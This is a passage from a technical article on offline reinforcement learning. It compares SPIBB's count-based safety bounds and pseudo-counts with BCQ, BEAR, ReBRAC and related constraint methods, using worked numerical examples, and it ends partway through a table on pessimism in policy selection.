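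Proofs that average whole returns, such as Scholl and colleagues' proof of their corrected theorem for Soft-SPIBB, also require the returns for each state-action pair to be independent. But if a helicopter spends five steps in one small region and then crashes, a kernel may count five visits there, although all five returns end in the same crash. Exact counts do not entirely remove this problem, because an agent on a grid can also visit the same pair several times in one episode.

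### All pairs at once

Policy iteration searches every state for the action with the highest estimated value, so one bad estimate among the well-sampled state-action pairs can make it choose the wrong action. The proof therefore needs the concentration bound to hold for all pairs at once, and it divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among them. With 25 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.1$, each of the 100 pairs gets 0.001.

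A continuous problem has infinitely many state-action pairs, so each pair's share is zero. Dividing the state space into cells makes the number finite, but the resulting bound is too loose to be useful. With the 2,500 cells described earlier for the helicopter, nine actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $V_{max} = 10$ and $N_\wedge = 10$, the bound's first term is about 7,500, while rewards on that task range from −1 to 10. Even with cells, the theorem would not strictly apply, because states within one cell can behave differently.

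Pseudo-counts can also introduce errors that $\delta$ does not cover. In a finite problem, $\delta$ covers the risk that an unlucky dataset produces a misleading average, which another dataset would probably correct. But if the distance measure ignores a feature that matters, the error affects the whole region in every new dataset, and no choice of $\delta$ describes that risk.

### The baseline and the value estimates

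The assumption of a known baseline can still hold with neural networks. In the original helicopter experiments, the baseline was a program that supplied its exact action probabilities. Simão and colleagues had to add a term to the slack only because they estimated the baseline's action probabilities from data.

The proof also requires the baseline to have collected the data. Otherwise, an action that the baseline takes half the time may never appear in the data. SPIBB must copy the baseline's probability for that action, so a value estimate with no data behind it gets a weight of one half in the state's estimated value. Laroche and colleagues tested this condition on the grid by collecting data with a random policy. Both SPIBB algorithms still beat the competing methods, but they were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and datasets of 20 trajectories or fewer.

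Exact policy evaluation is lost. In a finite model, policy iteration can solve the Bellman equation exactly, so all the remaining error comes from the model, but a neural network adds its own error. If its estimates of the baseline's Q-values are all within $\eta$ of the truth, it may overestimate one action by $\eta$ and underestimate another by $\eta$, so choosing between them can lose $2\eta$ at each step and $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the possible loss is 2, on a task where the baseline's average return is about 2.3 before discounting. In practice nobody knows $\eta$, and it may be far larger for actions outside the data.

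SPIBB-DQN also loses the second part of $\zeta$, the gain that the fitted model predicts, because it has no fitted model. The gain could be predicted from its Q-values instead, but overestimating an action's value would raise the prediction and make the slack look smaller just when the policy is most dangerous.

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly warns that applying bounds for linear models to the features of an arbitrary deep network can create false confidence, because those bounds assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, describe existing guarantees for safe policy improvement as largely limited to offline tabular problems, and develop their own for agents that keep interacting with the environment.

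### How loose the bound already was

The grid has 25 states and 4 actions. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $V_{max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the logarithmic term is

$$L = 26 \ln 2 + \ln 1000 \approx 24.93$$

Suppose a user will accept a loss of at most $\zeta = 0.1$. The condition that makes Basic RL safe, which applies to every pair, is

$$N \;\geq\; \frac{8V_{max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,L \;=\; 320{,}000 \times 24.93 \;\approx\; 8 \text{ million}$$

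SPIBB's own theorem has a higher requirement, although it applies only to pairs outside the bootstrapped set. Wienhöft and colleagues set the predicted gain to zero and obtain the same formula with 32 in place of 8, which gives about 32 million. The difference comes from a factor of 2 in the second step of the proof. Laroche and colleagues suspect a sharper argument would remove this factor, which would bring the figure back to 8 million, but they did not prove it.

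A predicted gain lowers the threshold, but the threshold would still be about 3.5 million if the fitted model predicted a gain of 0.2, the largest true gain available on the grid. Laroche and colleagues plotted grid results for thresholds of only 5 to 100.

| Threshold $N_\wedge$ | First term of $\zeta$ | What it means on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 253 | A return can never exceed 1 |
| 10 | 179 | |
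| 20 | 126 | |
| 100 | 56 | |
| 1,000 | 18 | |
| 319,000 | 1 | Equal to the largest possible return |
| 2 million | 0.4 | Equal to the baseline's whole performance |
| 32 million | 0.1 | The accepted loss |

The baseline scores 0.4 and no policy on the grid can score below zero, so without a predicted gain, the theorem rules out no possible score until the threshold passes 2 million. The largest datasets held 10,000 trajectories of roughly eighteen steps each, or about 180,000 transitions across all 100 state-action pairs. With a threshold of 32 million, every pair would therefore be in the bootstrapped set and SPIBB would return the baseline unchanged.

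These figures depend on the logarithm being under the square root, as it is in the appendix proof and in the restatement by Wienhöft and colleagues. Solving the theorem for $N_\wedge$ gives a formula proportional to $L$ only if the logarithm is under the root. If it were outside, the first term at $N_\wedge = 10$ would be 892 instead of 179.

At this threshold of ten records, the bound is uninformative even for a single step. It limits the error in each pair's next-state probabilities to 2.23, but that error can never exceed 2. The bound therefore allows every possible transition distribution, including one that sends the agent in the wrong direction every time. At least thirteen records are needed before it rules any out.

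Part of the looseness comes from the number of states. The proof allows for an action leading to any of the 25 squares, but a move on the grid has at most four outcomes. Wienhöft and colleagues reduce this excess by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the agent reached the first possible state, if not the second, and so on. The required count then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. For the grid, the simpler of their two bounds gives a required count of about 17 million. With 100 states, their approach still requires more than 10 million records per pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

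The experiments therefore started from a hand-picked threshold, computed the resulting slack, and used the tighter bounds to find a lower threshold with the same slack. On the grid, the policy then began to improve with about half as much data, but the slack was still far too large to reassure a user.

Laroche and colleagues also use the theorem to interpret SPIBB's performance on randomly generated problems, where it fell somewhat below a near-optimal baseline. They note that the theory predicts such a loss because it guarantees improvement only up to $\zeta$. This is true, but at their threshold of 10 the theorem would be equally consistent with a policy that never reached the goal.

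### The certificate and the mechanism

A certificate that cannot fail at practical settings gives the user no information, so losing it matters little. The soft constraint had lost its certificate before anyone added a neural network. Its main theorem assumes that the expected error at the next state-action pair is at most slightly larger than the error at the current one. Scholl and colleagues give a counterexample in which one state leads with equal probability to $n$ final states. The visits divide among them, so the error at each final state is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the error at the first state. With a discount factor above 0.71, two final states are enough to violate the assumption. On randomly generated problems, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and dataset that satisfied it for any discount factor above 0.6.

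The corrected algorithm has a valid theorem, but after the algorithm is tuned for performance, the theorem guarantees nothing. On the random problems, tuning gave $\epsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 1$. With these values, the theorem allows a loss of 40 on a task with a maximum return of 1, and even that bound holds only with probability at least zero.

Waiting for ten exact visits before trusting an action protects the agent far better than the bound guarantees. On the grid, a single record of "down" has a 5 per cent chance of showing a move up. With ten records, the chance that at least half show a move up is about 1 in 16,000. The theorem allows for the worst problem with 25 states and the worst possible errors, accumulated over twenty steps, and real tasks are usually far from this worst case.

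The calculation requires ten real attempts at the same action from the same square. If a pseudo-count of ten comes from other squares, the 1 in 16,000 figure no longer applies, and the true risk depends on how similar those squares are. Replacing counts with estimates therefore removes a protection that mattered in practice, and a table of theoretical slacks would not show this loss.

### When a pseudo-count is too high

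Suppose a cart rolls towards a ledge at the 10-metre mark. Moving forward takes it 1 metre further and gives a reward of 1, or −10 if it goes over the ledge. Stopping gives a reward of 0. The episode ends after one decision, so an action's value is its expected reward.

The data contain twenty forward moves from 8.5 metres, all successful. At 9.5 metres, where the baseline almost always stops, they contain many stops but no forward moves. The kernel gives states 1 metre apart a similarity of 0.5, so "forward" at 9.5 metres has a pseudo-count of 10, which is above the threshold of 5. A network trained on the successful moves estimates its value there as 1.

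| Count for "forward" at 9.5 m | New policy's probability of "forward" | Estimated value of the policy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Pseudo-count: 10 | 1 | 1 | −10 |

With the exact count, SPIBB copies the baseline and does exactly as well. With the pseudo-count, it drives over the ledge every time.

A threshold above 10 would prevent the accident with this dataset. But if the baseline keeps running and records 200 forward moves from 8.5 metres, the pseudo-count at 9.5 metres rises to 100. As such data accumulate, the kernel's pseudo-count eventually passes any fixed threshold, so collecting more data can make the policy less safe. Exact counting avoids this problem because moves from 8.5 metres would leave the count at 9.5 metres at zero.

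Scholl and colleagues found a related problem in finite settings when they tested DUIPI, an older algorithm that estimates the variance of each Q-value and lowers the value of uncertain actions. DUIPI sometimes chose actions that did not appear in the data. Performance improved strongly when they added a rule that sets the probability of any unrecorded action to zero where possible. The rule used exact counts to exclude actions that the uncertainty estimates had failed to exclude.

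### When a pseudo-count is too low

Undercounting keeps an action at its baseline probability, whether the action is good or bad. Suppose the baseline takes an action worth −2 a fifth of the time, and the data contain forty records of it. If differences in lighting reduce the pseudo-count to 3, SPIBB-DQN must keep taking the action a fifth of the time, which lowers the average value by 0.4 compared with taking an alternative worth 0 instead.

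The new policy does no worse than the baseline in that state, so this is not a safety failure in SPIBB's sense, but it does affect how people tune the method. If pseudo-counts are too low in some regions and too high in others, no single threshold suits both. Lowering the threshold to allow improvements where the counts are too low also allows untested actions where they are too high. Because the improvements raise average performance, tuning for that average may favour a threshold that is too low for the regions with inflated counts.

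### When the network spreads an error

In a table, a lucky outcome for a rare state-action pair affects other pairs only through Bellman updates, where the baseline's probability of taking that action limits its weight. When a network trains on the same outcome, the estimates for unrelated pairs also change. One record among thousands rarely shifts those estimates much, and a small shift can reverse the order of two actions only if their values are nearly equal, but repeated updates can do more damage.

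Suppose action A has twenty accurate records. It pays 1 and leads to a state where every action is worth 0. The baseline takes one action there, $r$, 5 per cent of the time, and the data happen to contain no example of it. The network has to extrapolate, and because of the shared weights it gives $r$ twice whatever value it gives A. The other actions in that state have accurate estimates of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of A settles where

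$$Q(A) = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 2\,Q(A)$$

The result is about 1.10, so a well-sampled action is overvalued by 10 per cent even though all its own records are accurate. Plain DQN would choose $r$ in the next state. Each update would then multiply the old value of A by 1.8 and add 1, so the estimate would grow without limit.

SPIBB-DQN's constraint thus limits the damage from a copied action's unreliable value, but how well it does so depends on whether the baseline collected the data. If another policy did, the baseline might take $r$ half the time even though the data contain no example of it. The value of A would then settle at 10. The agent could prefer A to a safer action worth 3, and the constraint would not prevent this because both actions would count as well sampled.

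The tabular proof also benefits from the fact that values computed in the fitted model cannot exceed $V_{max}$. A network's output has no such bound unless the programmer imposes one. Clipping the targets to the possible range of returns is an easy precaution, but an error within that range can still change the policy.

### What repeated runs can establish

SPIBB-DQN can be defended on its experimental results. The theorem gives no useful guarantee at practical thresholds, so people have always relied on experiments, and in the helicopter experiments SPIBB-DQN's worst runs were better than the baseline's. This is good evidence that the method works on the helicopter task, but it doesn't show that the method is safe on other tasks.

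Repeated runs can also test the theorem's guarantee directly on one task, provided that each run uses a new dataset. If 70 out of 1,000 policies scored below the baseline, the failure rate would be 7 per cent, with a sampling error of less than 2 percentage points either way, and so below 10 per cent. This would be a stronger result than the guarantee with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, which counts a policy as a failure only if it scores more than 0.1 below the baseline.

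The original helicopter experiments fall well short of this because they used only 20 datasets of each size. Even if none of the 20 had produced a bad policy, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The 10%-CVaR averages the worst tenth of runs, so it can also hide a disastrous result that occurs once in a thousand runs.

More datasets from the same simulator would solve these problems but would not show how the method performs on a new task. Laroche and colleagues varied the noise, which tests one kind of change, but every run used the same layout, state features and distance measure. If that measure suits the task, nearly every dataset gives a good policy, but if it barely separates the edge of a cliff from the ground before it, the same error may occur in every dataset. The relevant sample size for a new task is the number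 of different tasks tested, which is only a handful for SPIBB-DQN.

The evidence for the tabular algorithm covers a wider range of tasks. Its random-problem benchmark generated a new environment for each of 100,000 runs, although all the environments were small and came from one generator. These experiments also used exact counts, which have the same meaning in every finite problem. The meaning of a pseudo-count depends on its features and kernel width, which a user has to choose again for each task.

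A hospital or network operator must also choose the threshold without a simulator. Safe policy improvement is meant to avoid running candidate policies to see which ones fail.

Such a user could set some data aside and test the finished policy on it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) does this for policies that choose between two actions. Its algorithm uses one part of the data to propose a policy and another to compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement over the baseline. Where the proposed policy abstains, the algorithm uses the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the error rate stayed at or below the intended 5 per cent. The check does not need visit counts, so an error in a pseudo-count could not invalidate it.

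A held-out test is much harder for long sequences of decisions. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) reweights recorded trajectories by how likely the new policy is to produce them. It does not need a finite state space, but its estimates vary widely, and Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the data needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. On their grid, the best compromise for HCPI was $\delta = 0.9$, a confidence level of only 10 per cent.

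## How do BCQ and BEAR differ from baseline bootstrapping?

BCQ and BEAR are offline algorithms from 2019 that limit the learned policy to actions the behaviour policy was likely to take. They need neither counts nor a known baseline, so they avoid most of the problems with pseudo-counts. However, an action can be likely in a state that rarely appears in the data. BCQ and BEAR may then choose that action because of one lucky outcome, whereas SPIBB would copy the baseline.

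### Extrapolation error

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) introduces BCQ to prevent what it calls extrapolation error. This is the error in a value estimate whose target uses an action with little or no data in the next state. A Q-network outputs a value for every action, but no training example corrects its values for actions missing from the data. Some of these values are too high, and the maximum in the target selects them, as in offline DQN.

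This can happen even with perfect data and no randomness. In one of their examples, "go" in the first of two states earns 1 and leads to the second state, where "back" earns nothing and returns the agent to the first. The data contain only these two transitions, which are optimal. A learner that generalises between states has one record of each action, so it gives each action the same value in both states. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are 5.26 for "go" and 4.74 for "back". The agent therefore chooses "go" in the second state, where the data have no record of it, and stays there earning nothing.

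Fujimoto and colleagues also trained pairs of agents with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. Both agents learned from the same transitions at the same time, but only the first chose the actions. The second did much worse in every trial. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained SAC on expert data for a simulated robot. They found negative returns and enormous Q-values even with larger datasets, so more data does not necessarily help.

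Fujimoto and colleagues list three causes of extrapolation error: missing data, too few samples to estimate random transitions, and training that gives most weight to state-action pairs the new policy may seldom visit. BCQ mainly addresses missing data. SPIBB's count also guards against having too few samples.

### BCQ step by step

The version of BCQ for finite problems, batch-constrained Q-learning, changes only the maximum in the target:

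$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (x',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(x',a')$$

In the two-state example, the data contain no "go" in the second state, so the agent correctly takes "back".

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. One record of each pair is enough because an action taken in a given state always has the same result. The proof also requires the data to include an action for every recorded next state, unless the episode ends there. Complete trajectories meet this condition.

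"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" concludes that the learned policy will match or beat the behaviour policy from any recorded state. This is too strong if the behaviour policy is partly random. Suppose it chooses with equal probability between an action worth 10 and one worth 0, and the data contain a single visit, on which it chose the worse action. Batch-constrained Q-learning must take that action and earns 0, while the behaviour policy averages 5. SPIBB with a known baseline would keep the equal probabilities and also average 5.

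Continuous actions almost never repeat exactly, so BCQ replaces the list of recorded actions with a generative model. It computes the target for a next state $x'$ in four steps:

1. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, proposes ten actions for $x'$.
2. A second network shifts each proposal by at most $\Phi$ towards a higher estimated value.
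3. Two Q-networks score each shifted action. BCQ adds 0.75 times the lower score to 0.25 times the higher one.
4. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best combined score.

When the agent acts, it generates and shifts ten proposals in the same way and takes the one that the first Q-network scores highest.

The weighting in step 3 lowers an action's score when the networks disagree about it. For example, scores of 2 and 6 combine to 3, so an action that both networks score at 3.5 is chosen instead.

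Drawing ten proposals makes BCQ unlikely to consider rare actions but doesn't exclude them. If the model reproduces the behaviour policy exactly, an action with a probability of one third appears among the ten 98 per cent of the time, and one with a probability of 1 per cent appears about 10 per cent of the time. BCQ imitates the data when it uses one proposal and no shift, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when proposals and shifts are unlimited. On expert data, Fujimoto and colleagues found that larger shifts lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable.

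### Discrete BCQ and the worked state

A short list of actions makes sampling unnecessary. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, train a network to predict the recorded action from the state. Write $\mu(a|x)$ for the probability it gives to action $a$. Discrete BCQ allows the action if

$$\frac{\mu(a|x)}{\max_{a'} \mu(a'|x)} > \tau$$

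and uses the highest Q-value among the allowed actions. At $\tau = 0$ this is DQN, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 only the most likely action remains. The experiments used $\tau = 0.3$.

The table applies this rule to the state from the SPIBB-DQN section, assuming the network predicts the baseline's probabilities exactly. The last two columns give the weight of each Q-value in the target.

| Action | Baseline | Relative probability | Pseudo-count | Q-value | SPIBB-DQN, $N_\wedge = 5$ | Discrete BCQ, $\tau = 0.3$ |
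|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.4 | 1 | 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.3 | 0.75 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| $a_4$ | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.1 | 0 |

BCQ excludes $a_4$ but allows $a_3$, so its target is $0.9 \times 4.0 = 3.6$, the same as plain DQN's. SPIBB-DQN's target is 1.485. If all the pseudo-counts were a hundred times higher, SPIBB-DQN's target would also be 3.6, and BCQ's would not change.

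At $\tau = 0.5$, BCQ would exclude $a_3$ too, and its target would fall to 1.35. This is lower than SPIBB-DQN's target because SPIBB-DQN still includes the doubtful 4.0 with a weight of 0.2. A strict probability threshold can therefore be more cautious than SPIBB, but it applies equally to actions that have plenty of data.

The threshold may also explain why discrete BCQ mostly just matched the policy that collected the data on Atari games. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues collected the data with a partly trained DQN that acted at random up to 20 per cent of the time. In a game with six actions, every action except the DQN's preferred one then has at most 4 per cent of the preferred action's probability, far below the threshold of 30 per cent. With an accurate behaviour model, BCQ could take only the preferred action. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the outcome as closer to "robust imitation"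 than to true batch reinforcement learning.

### BEAR step by step

BEAR stands for bootstrapping error accumulation reduction, where "bootstrapping" has its temporal-difference sense. Kumar and colleagues argue that BCQ keeps the learned policy too close to the behaviour policy's distribution. They propose requiring only that it stay within that distribution's support, the set of actions that the behaviour policy takes with non-negligible probability.

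Suppose the behaviour policy takes each of four actions a quarter of the time, and only one of them gives a reward. The data cover all four, so the agent can safely learn to take the good one every time. A support constraint allows this, but a distribution constraint may not. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, must stay below 0.1, the agent can take the good action only about 46 per cent of the time.

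BCQ is less restrictive than that in this example, because its ten proposals would include the good action 94 per cent of the time. The criticism is stronger when actions have many dimensions and ten proposals cover little of the range.

BEAR trains an actor and several Q-networks, or critics:

1. A behaviour model learns a distribution of recorded actions for each state.
2. To compute a target, BEAR samples several actions from the actor in the next state. It scores them with a weighted mixture of the lowest and highest critic estimates, as BCQ does, and keeps the best.
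3. The actor learns to choose actions for which the lowest critic estimate is high, while its actions stay close to samples from the behaviour model.
4. When the agent acts, it samples several actions from the actor and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

BEAR measures closeness in step 3 by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For $n$ actions $a_i$ from the actor and $m$ actions $b_j$ from the behaviour model,

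$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(a_i,a_{i'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(a_i,b_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(b_j,b_{j'})$$

where the kernel $k$ measures the similarity of two actions. The MMD is low when actions from the two groups are about as similar to each other as actions within each group. Kumar and colleagues required its average over the recorded states to stay below 0.05.

With unlimited samples, MMD compares whole distributions. Kumar and colleagues deliberately use few samples, because a few actions are enough to estimate roughly where a distribution lies but not its exact shape. Four samples worked better than ten. In their small-sample simulations, samples from a uniform distribution over a normal distribution's support were about as close, by MMD, to samples from the normal distribution as a second set of normal samples was.

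In practice, BEAR lies somewhere between a support constraint and a distribution constraint. With a normally distributed behaviour policy, four samples from each side and a wide Laplacian kernel, the type that Kumar and colleagues mostly used, the expected squared MMD is about 0.56 for an actor that copies the behaviour policy, 0.75 for one that always takes the average action, and 3.2 for one that always takes an action two standard deviations from the average. These values are in units of the behaviour policy's standard deviation divided by the kernel width. The last actor has by far the largest MMD, even though its action may be well inside the support.

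### The allowed policies side by side

Write $\mu(a|x)$ for the behaviour policy. As before, $\mathfrak{B}$ is the bootstrapped set, which holds the pairs with fewer than $N_\wedge$ records. With discrete actions, the three sets of allowed policies are:

$$\Pi_{\text{SPIBB}} = \{\pi : \pi = \pi_b \ \text{ on } \ \mathfrak{B}\}$$

$$\Pi_{\text{BCQ}} = \{\pi : \pi(a|x) = 0 \ \text{ if } \ \mu(a|x) \leq \tau \max_{a'}\mu(a'|x)\}$$

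$$\Pi_{\text{BEAR}} = \{\pi : \pi(a|x) = 0 \ \text{ if } \ \mu(a|x) < \epsilon\}$$

SPIBB tests how many times a state-action pair occurs in the data, whereas BCQ and BEAR test how probable the action is in that state. If an action fails the test, SPIBB keeps it at the baseline's probability, while BCQ and BEAR exclude it.

The SPIBB set therefore always contains the baseline, but the BCQ and BEAR sets may not. Suppose a cleaning robot can leave a room only by pressing a door button, and under the baseline it presses the button on 1 per cent of steps. Discrete BCQ with $\tau = 0.3$ excludes pressing, so the robot never leaves. If the data contain only one press, SPIBB keeps the baseline's 1 per cent probability of pressing. With thirty presses in the data, the robot can learn to press whenever the room is clean.

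Kumar and colleagues describe SPIBB as similar to BEAR because it also constrains the policy to the behaviour policy's support. That is true when the baseline collected the data, since SPIBB then gives no probability to actions the baseline never takes. But their description omits that SPIBB also uses the count to restrict actions inside the support.

### Three visits or three thousand

In two example states, the baseline takes action A two thirds of the time and action B one third of the time. The data contain 3 visits to the first state and 3,000 to the second. A third row covers another well-visited state, where the baseline takes its most common action two thirds of the time and action C 1 per cent of the time.

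| Action | Visits to the state | Probability | Records | SPIBB, $N_\wedge = 5$ | BCQ, $\tau = 0.3$ | BEAR, $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | copies the baseline | allowed | allowed |
| B | 3,000 | 1/3 | 1,000 | free to change | allowed | allowed |
| C | 3,000 | 0.01 | 30 | free to change | excluded | excluded |

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while B gives 10 or −10 with equal probability, so its average reward is 0. After 1,000 records, the recorded average for B is almost certainly below 1, and all three methods choose A. In the state with three visits, B's only recorded reward may be +10. BCQ and BEAR then choose B every time and get an average reward of 0. SPIBB copies the baseline because both actions are rare, and gets an average reward of 0.67.

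BEAR's critics don't prevent this mistake, because they all learn from the same record. Kumar and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible network should have a low error on any action inside the support, however rarely it occurs. A network can fit a single record closely, but that record may be misleading.

The problem also appears in BEAR's theory. Its error bound contains the factor

$$1 + \frac{\gamma(1-\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)f(\epsilon)}$$

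where $f(\epsilon)$ is the smallest share of the data for any state that an allowed policy can reach. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a reachable state that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, the factor is about 8,100. The action threshold $\epsilon$ does not put any useful lower limit on how rare such a state can be.

In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) built small problems that exploit this weakness. On these problems, the finite versions of BCQ and BEAR found the best policy less often as the dataset grew, because rare, misleading events began to appear. They recovered only once there was enough data to correct the estimates.

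SPIBB avoids this failure when the baseline is known, but Liu and colleagues found that it can fail when the baseline is estimated. If the baseline takes a bad action 1 per cent of the time and that action happens to occur once in three visits to a state, its estimated probability is one third. SPIBB then takes the bad action about 33 times as often as the baseline does.

Their own marginalized behavior supported (MBS) algorithms apply a threshold $b$ to each state-action pair's estimated share of the whole dataset. With $n$ transitions, this works like a count threshold of $bn$. A pair below the threshold gets a value of 0 in the target, so the policy tends to avoid it instead of copying the baseline. As with GPC-SAC's floor at zero, this is pessimistic only if returns cannot be negative. Otherwise, a user would first have to shift the rewards.

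### Random transitions

BCQ's theorem covers only deterministic environments. If transitions are random, evaluating a policy without error requires the transition frequencies in the dataset to equal the true probabilities for every state-action pair the policy visits. Fujimoto and colleagues note that this may take infinitely many samples.

The SPIBB grid experiments suggest what happens with fewer samples. Basic RL in effect chose only among recorded actions, as batch-constrained Q-learning does, but rarely tried actions still led it to catastrophic policies. A threshold on action probability would probably have prevented some of these failures, but not those caused by an action that is common in a square the agent rarely reaches.

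SPIBB's count threshold can be stricter than necessary in a deterministic environment. One record of an action in a given state shows its outcome as well as ten do, but with a threshold of 10, SPIBB copies the baseline for that action until it has ten records. BCQ's rule therefore suits the noise-free D4RL robot tasks, while SPIBB's suits the noisy helicopter task.

### What each method needs

| | SPIBB-DQN | BCQ | BEAR |
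|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's probabilities | known or estimated | not needed | not needed |
| Behaviour model | only to estimate an unknown baseline | generative model or action classifier | source of sample actions |
| Count | pseudo-count for each action | none | none |
| Type of action | short list | continuous, or a list in the discrete version | continuous |
| Main settings | $N_\wedge$, kernel width | $\tau$, or $\Phi$ and the number of proposals | MMD limit, kernel, number of samples |

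A behaviour model is usually easier to train than a pseudo-count because every record includes the correct label, which is the action taken. This can help in the traffic-light example, where a distance-based pseudo-count barely separates red from green. Training a network to predict the recorded action encourages it to learn the difference, because the few pixels of the lamp determine whether the vehicle drives or waits. If it succeeds, BCQ excludes driving on at red. The behaviour model still does not show how many visits that prediction is based on.

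Multiplying a state count by the predicted action probability would combine the two kinds of information. Liu and colleagues do something similar for continuous actions. They keep BCQ's limit on actions and add a second variational autoencoder that scores how typical each recorded state is. The algorithm then assigns a value of 0 to the least typical 2 per cent.

### Later constraint methods

TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, does without the generative model. It takes an ordinary actor-critic algorithm and adds a penalty when the actor's action differs from the recorded one. ReBRAC, from 2023, can apply such a penalty in both the actor and the critic. Leaving out a scaling factor, the actor maximises the first expression below and the critic learns from the second:

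$$Q(x,\pi(x)) - \beta_1\|\pi(x)-a\|^2$$

$$r + \gamma\big(Q(x',\pi(x')) - \beta_2\|\pi(x')-a'\|^2\big)$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the recorded actions. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) describes TD3+BC as roughly ReBRAC with $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, but without ReBRAC's larger networks, larger training batches and layer normalisation.

The penalties depend on distance from a recorded action, so they are no stronger for an action recorded once than for one recorded a thousand times. They also need tuning. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the best ReBRAC settings for 18 robot datasets, which range from 0.001 to 0.1 for $\beta_1$ and from 0 to 0.5 for $\beta_2$.

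Implicit Q-learning (IQL) leaves unrecorded actions out of its targets. It estimates a state's value by expectile regression, which gives underestimates more weight than overestimates, so the result lies close to the best recorded action's value. In the state with three visits, the recorded values are 1, 1 and 10. With weights of 0.9 for underestimates and 0.1 for overestimates, the estimate is about 8.4, although the baseline's true average is 0.67. IQL can therefore still overestimate a state's value because of one lucky record.

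*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides these methods into density constraints, support constraints and sample constraints, which allow only recorded actions. It proposes a fourth kind, based on the neighbourhood of recorded actions.

Any method that stays close to the data can also learn bad behaviour from it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*, therefore remove episodes with below-average rewards before training, and report better results for BEAR, TD3+BC and IQL. When outcomes are random, this filter can make an action look better than it is. In the state with 3,000 visits, if each visit is a one-step episode, it would remove every record in which B gave a reward of −10 and keep the roughly 500 in which B gave 10. Even an exact count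 of the remaining records would not reveal the problem.

Constraint methods are still widely used. *Scaling Offline RL via Efficient and Expressive Shortcut Models* (2025) and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) both use IQL and ReBRAC as standard comparisons. Newer policies often generate actions with diffusion or flow models, which can represent several good actions in one state. In *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), Tarasov and Katzschmann combine a flow-based actor with penalties for departing from the data. In their own tests, their method averages 74.8 across ten OGBench task categories, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method. They tried about 600 configurations on six tasks during development, then tuned two penalty coefficients for the main comparisons.

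*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) adds an uncertainty estimate to ReBRAC. It weights the value term in the actor's update according to how much an ensemble of critics disagrees about the gain from replacing the recorded action with the policy's action. It leaves ReBRAC's two penalties unchanged.

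## Is it better to limit distance from the data or uncertainty about it?

BCQ, BEAR and ReBRAC limit how far a policy may move from the recorded actions, while count penalties limit how uncertain the policy's value may be. In theory, limiting uncertainty is better because the policy can then change freely wherever data are plentiful. Few neural-network experiments have directly tested this advantage, which depends on estimating uncertainty reliably.

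### Why overestimates cost more than underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, study methods that estimate the value of every candidate policy from a fixed dataset and choose the highest. Write $v(\pi)$ for a policy's true value, $\hat{v}(\pi)$ for its estimate, $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $\hat{\pi}$ for the chosen one. The regret, which is the value lost by not choosing $\pi^*$, satisfies

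$$v(\pi^*) - v(\hat{\pi}) \;\leq\; \inf_\pi \Big( [v(\pi^*) - v(\pi)] + [v(\pi) - \hat{v}(\pi)] \Big) + \sup_\pi \Big( \hat{v}(\pi) - v(\pi) \Big)$$

The infimum is the smallest value over all policies, so it is low if at least one good policy is not badly underestimated. The supremum is the largest overestimate of any policy, so one bad policy with an inflated estimate makes it high.

Suppose there are three policies, and the data give a reliable limit on the error in each estimate.

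| Policy | True value | Estimate | Error limit | Estimate minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

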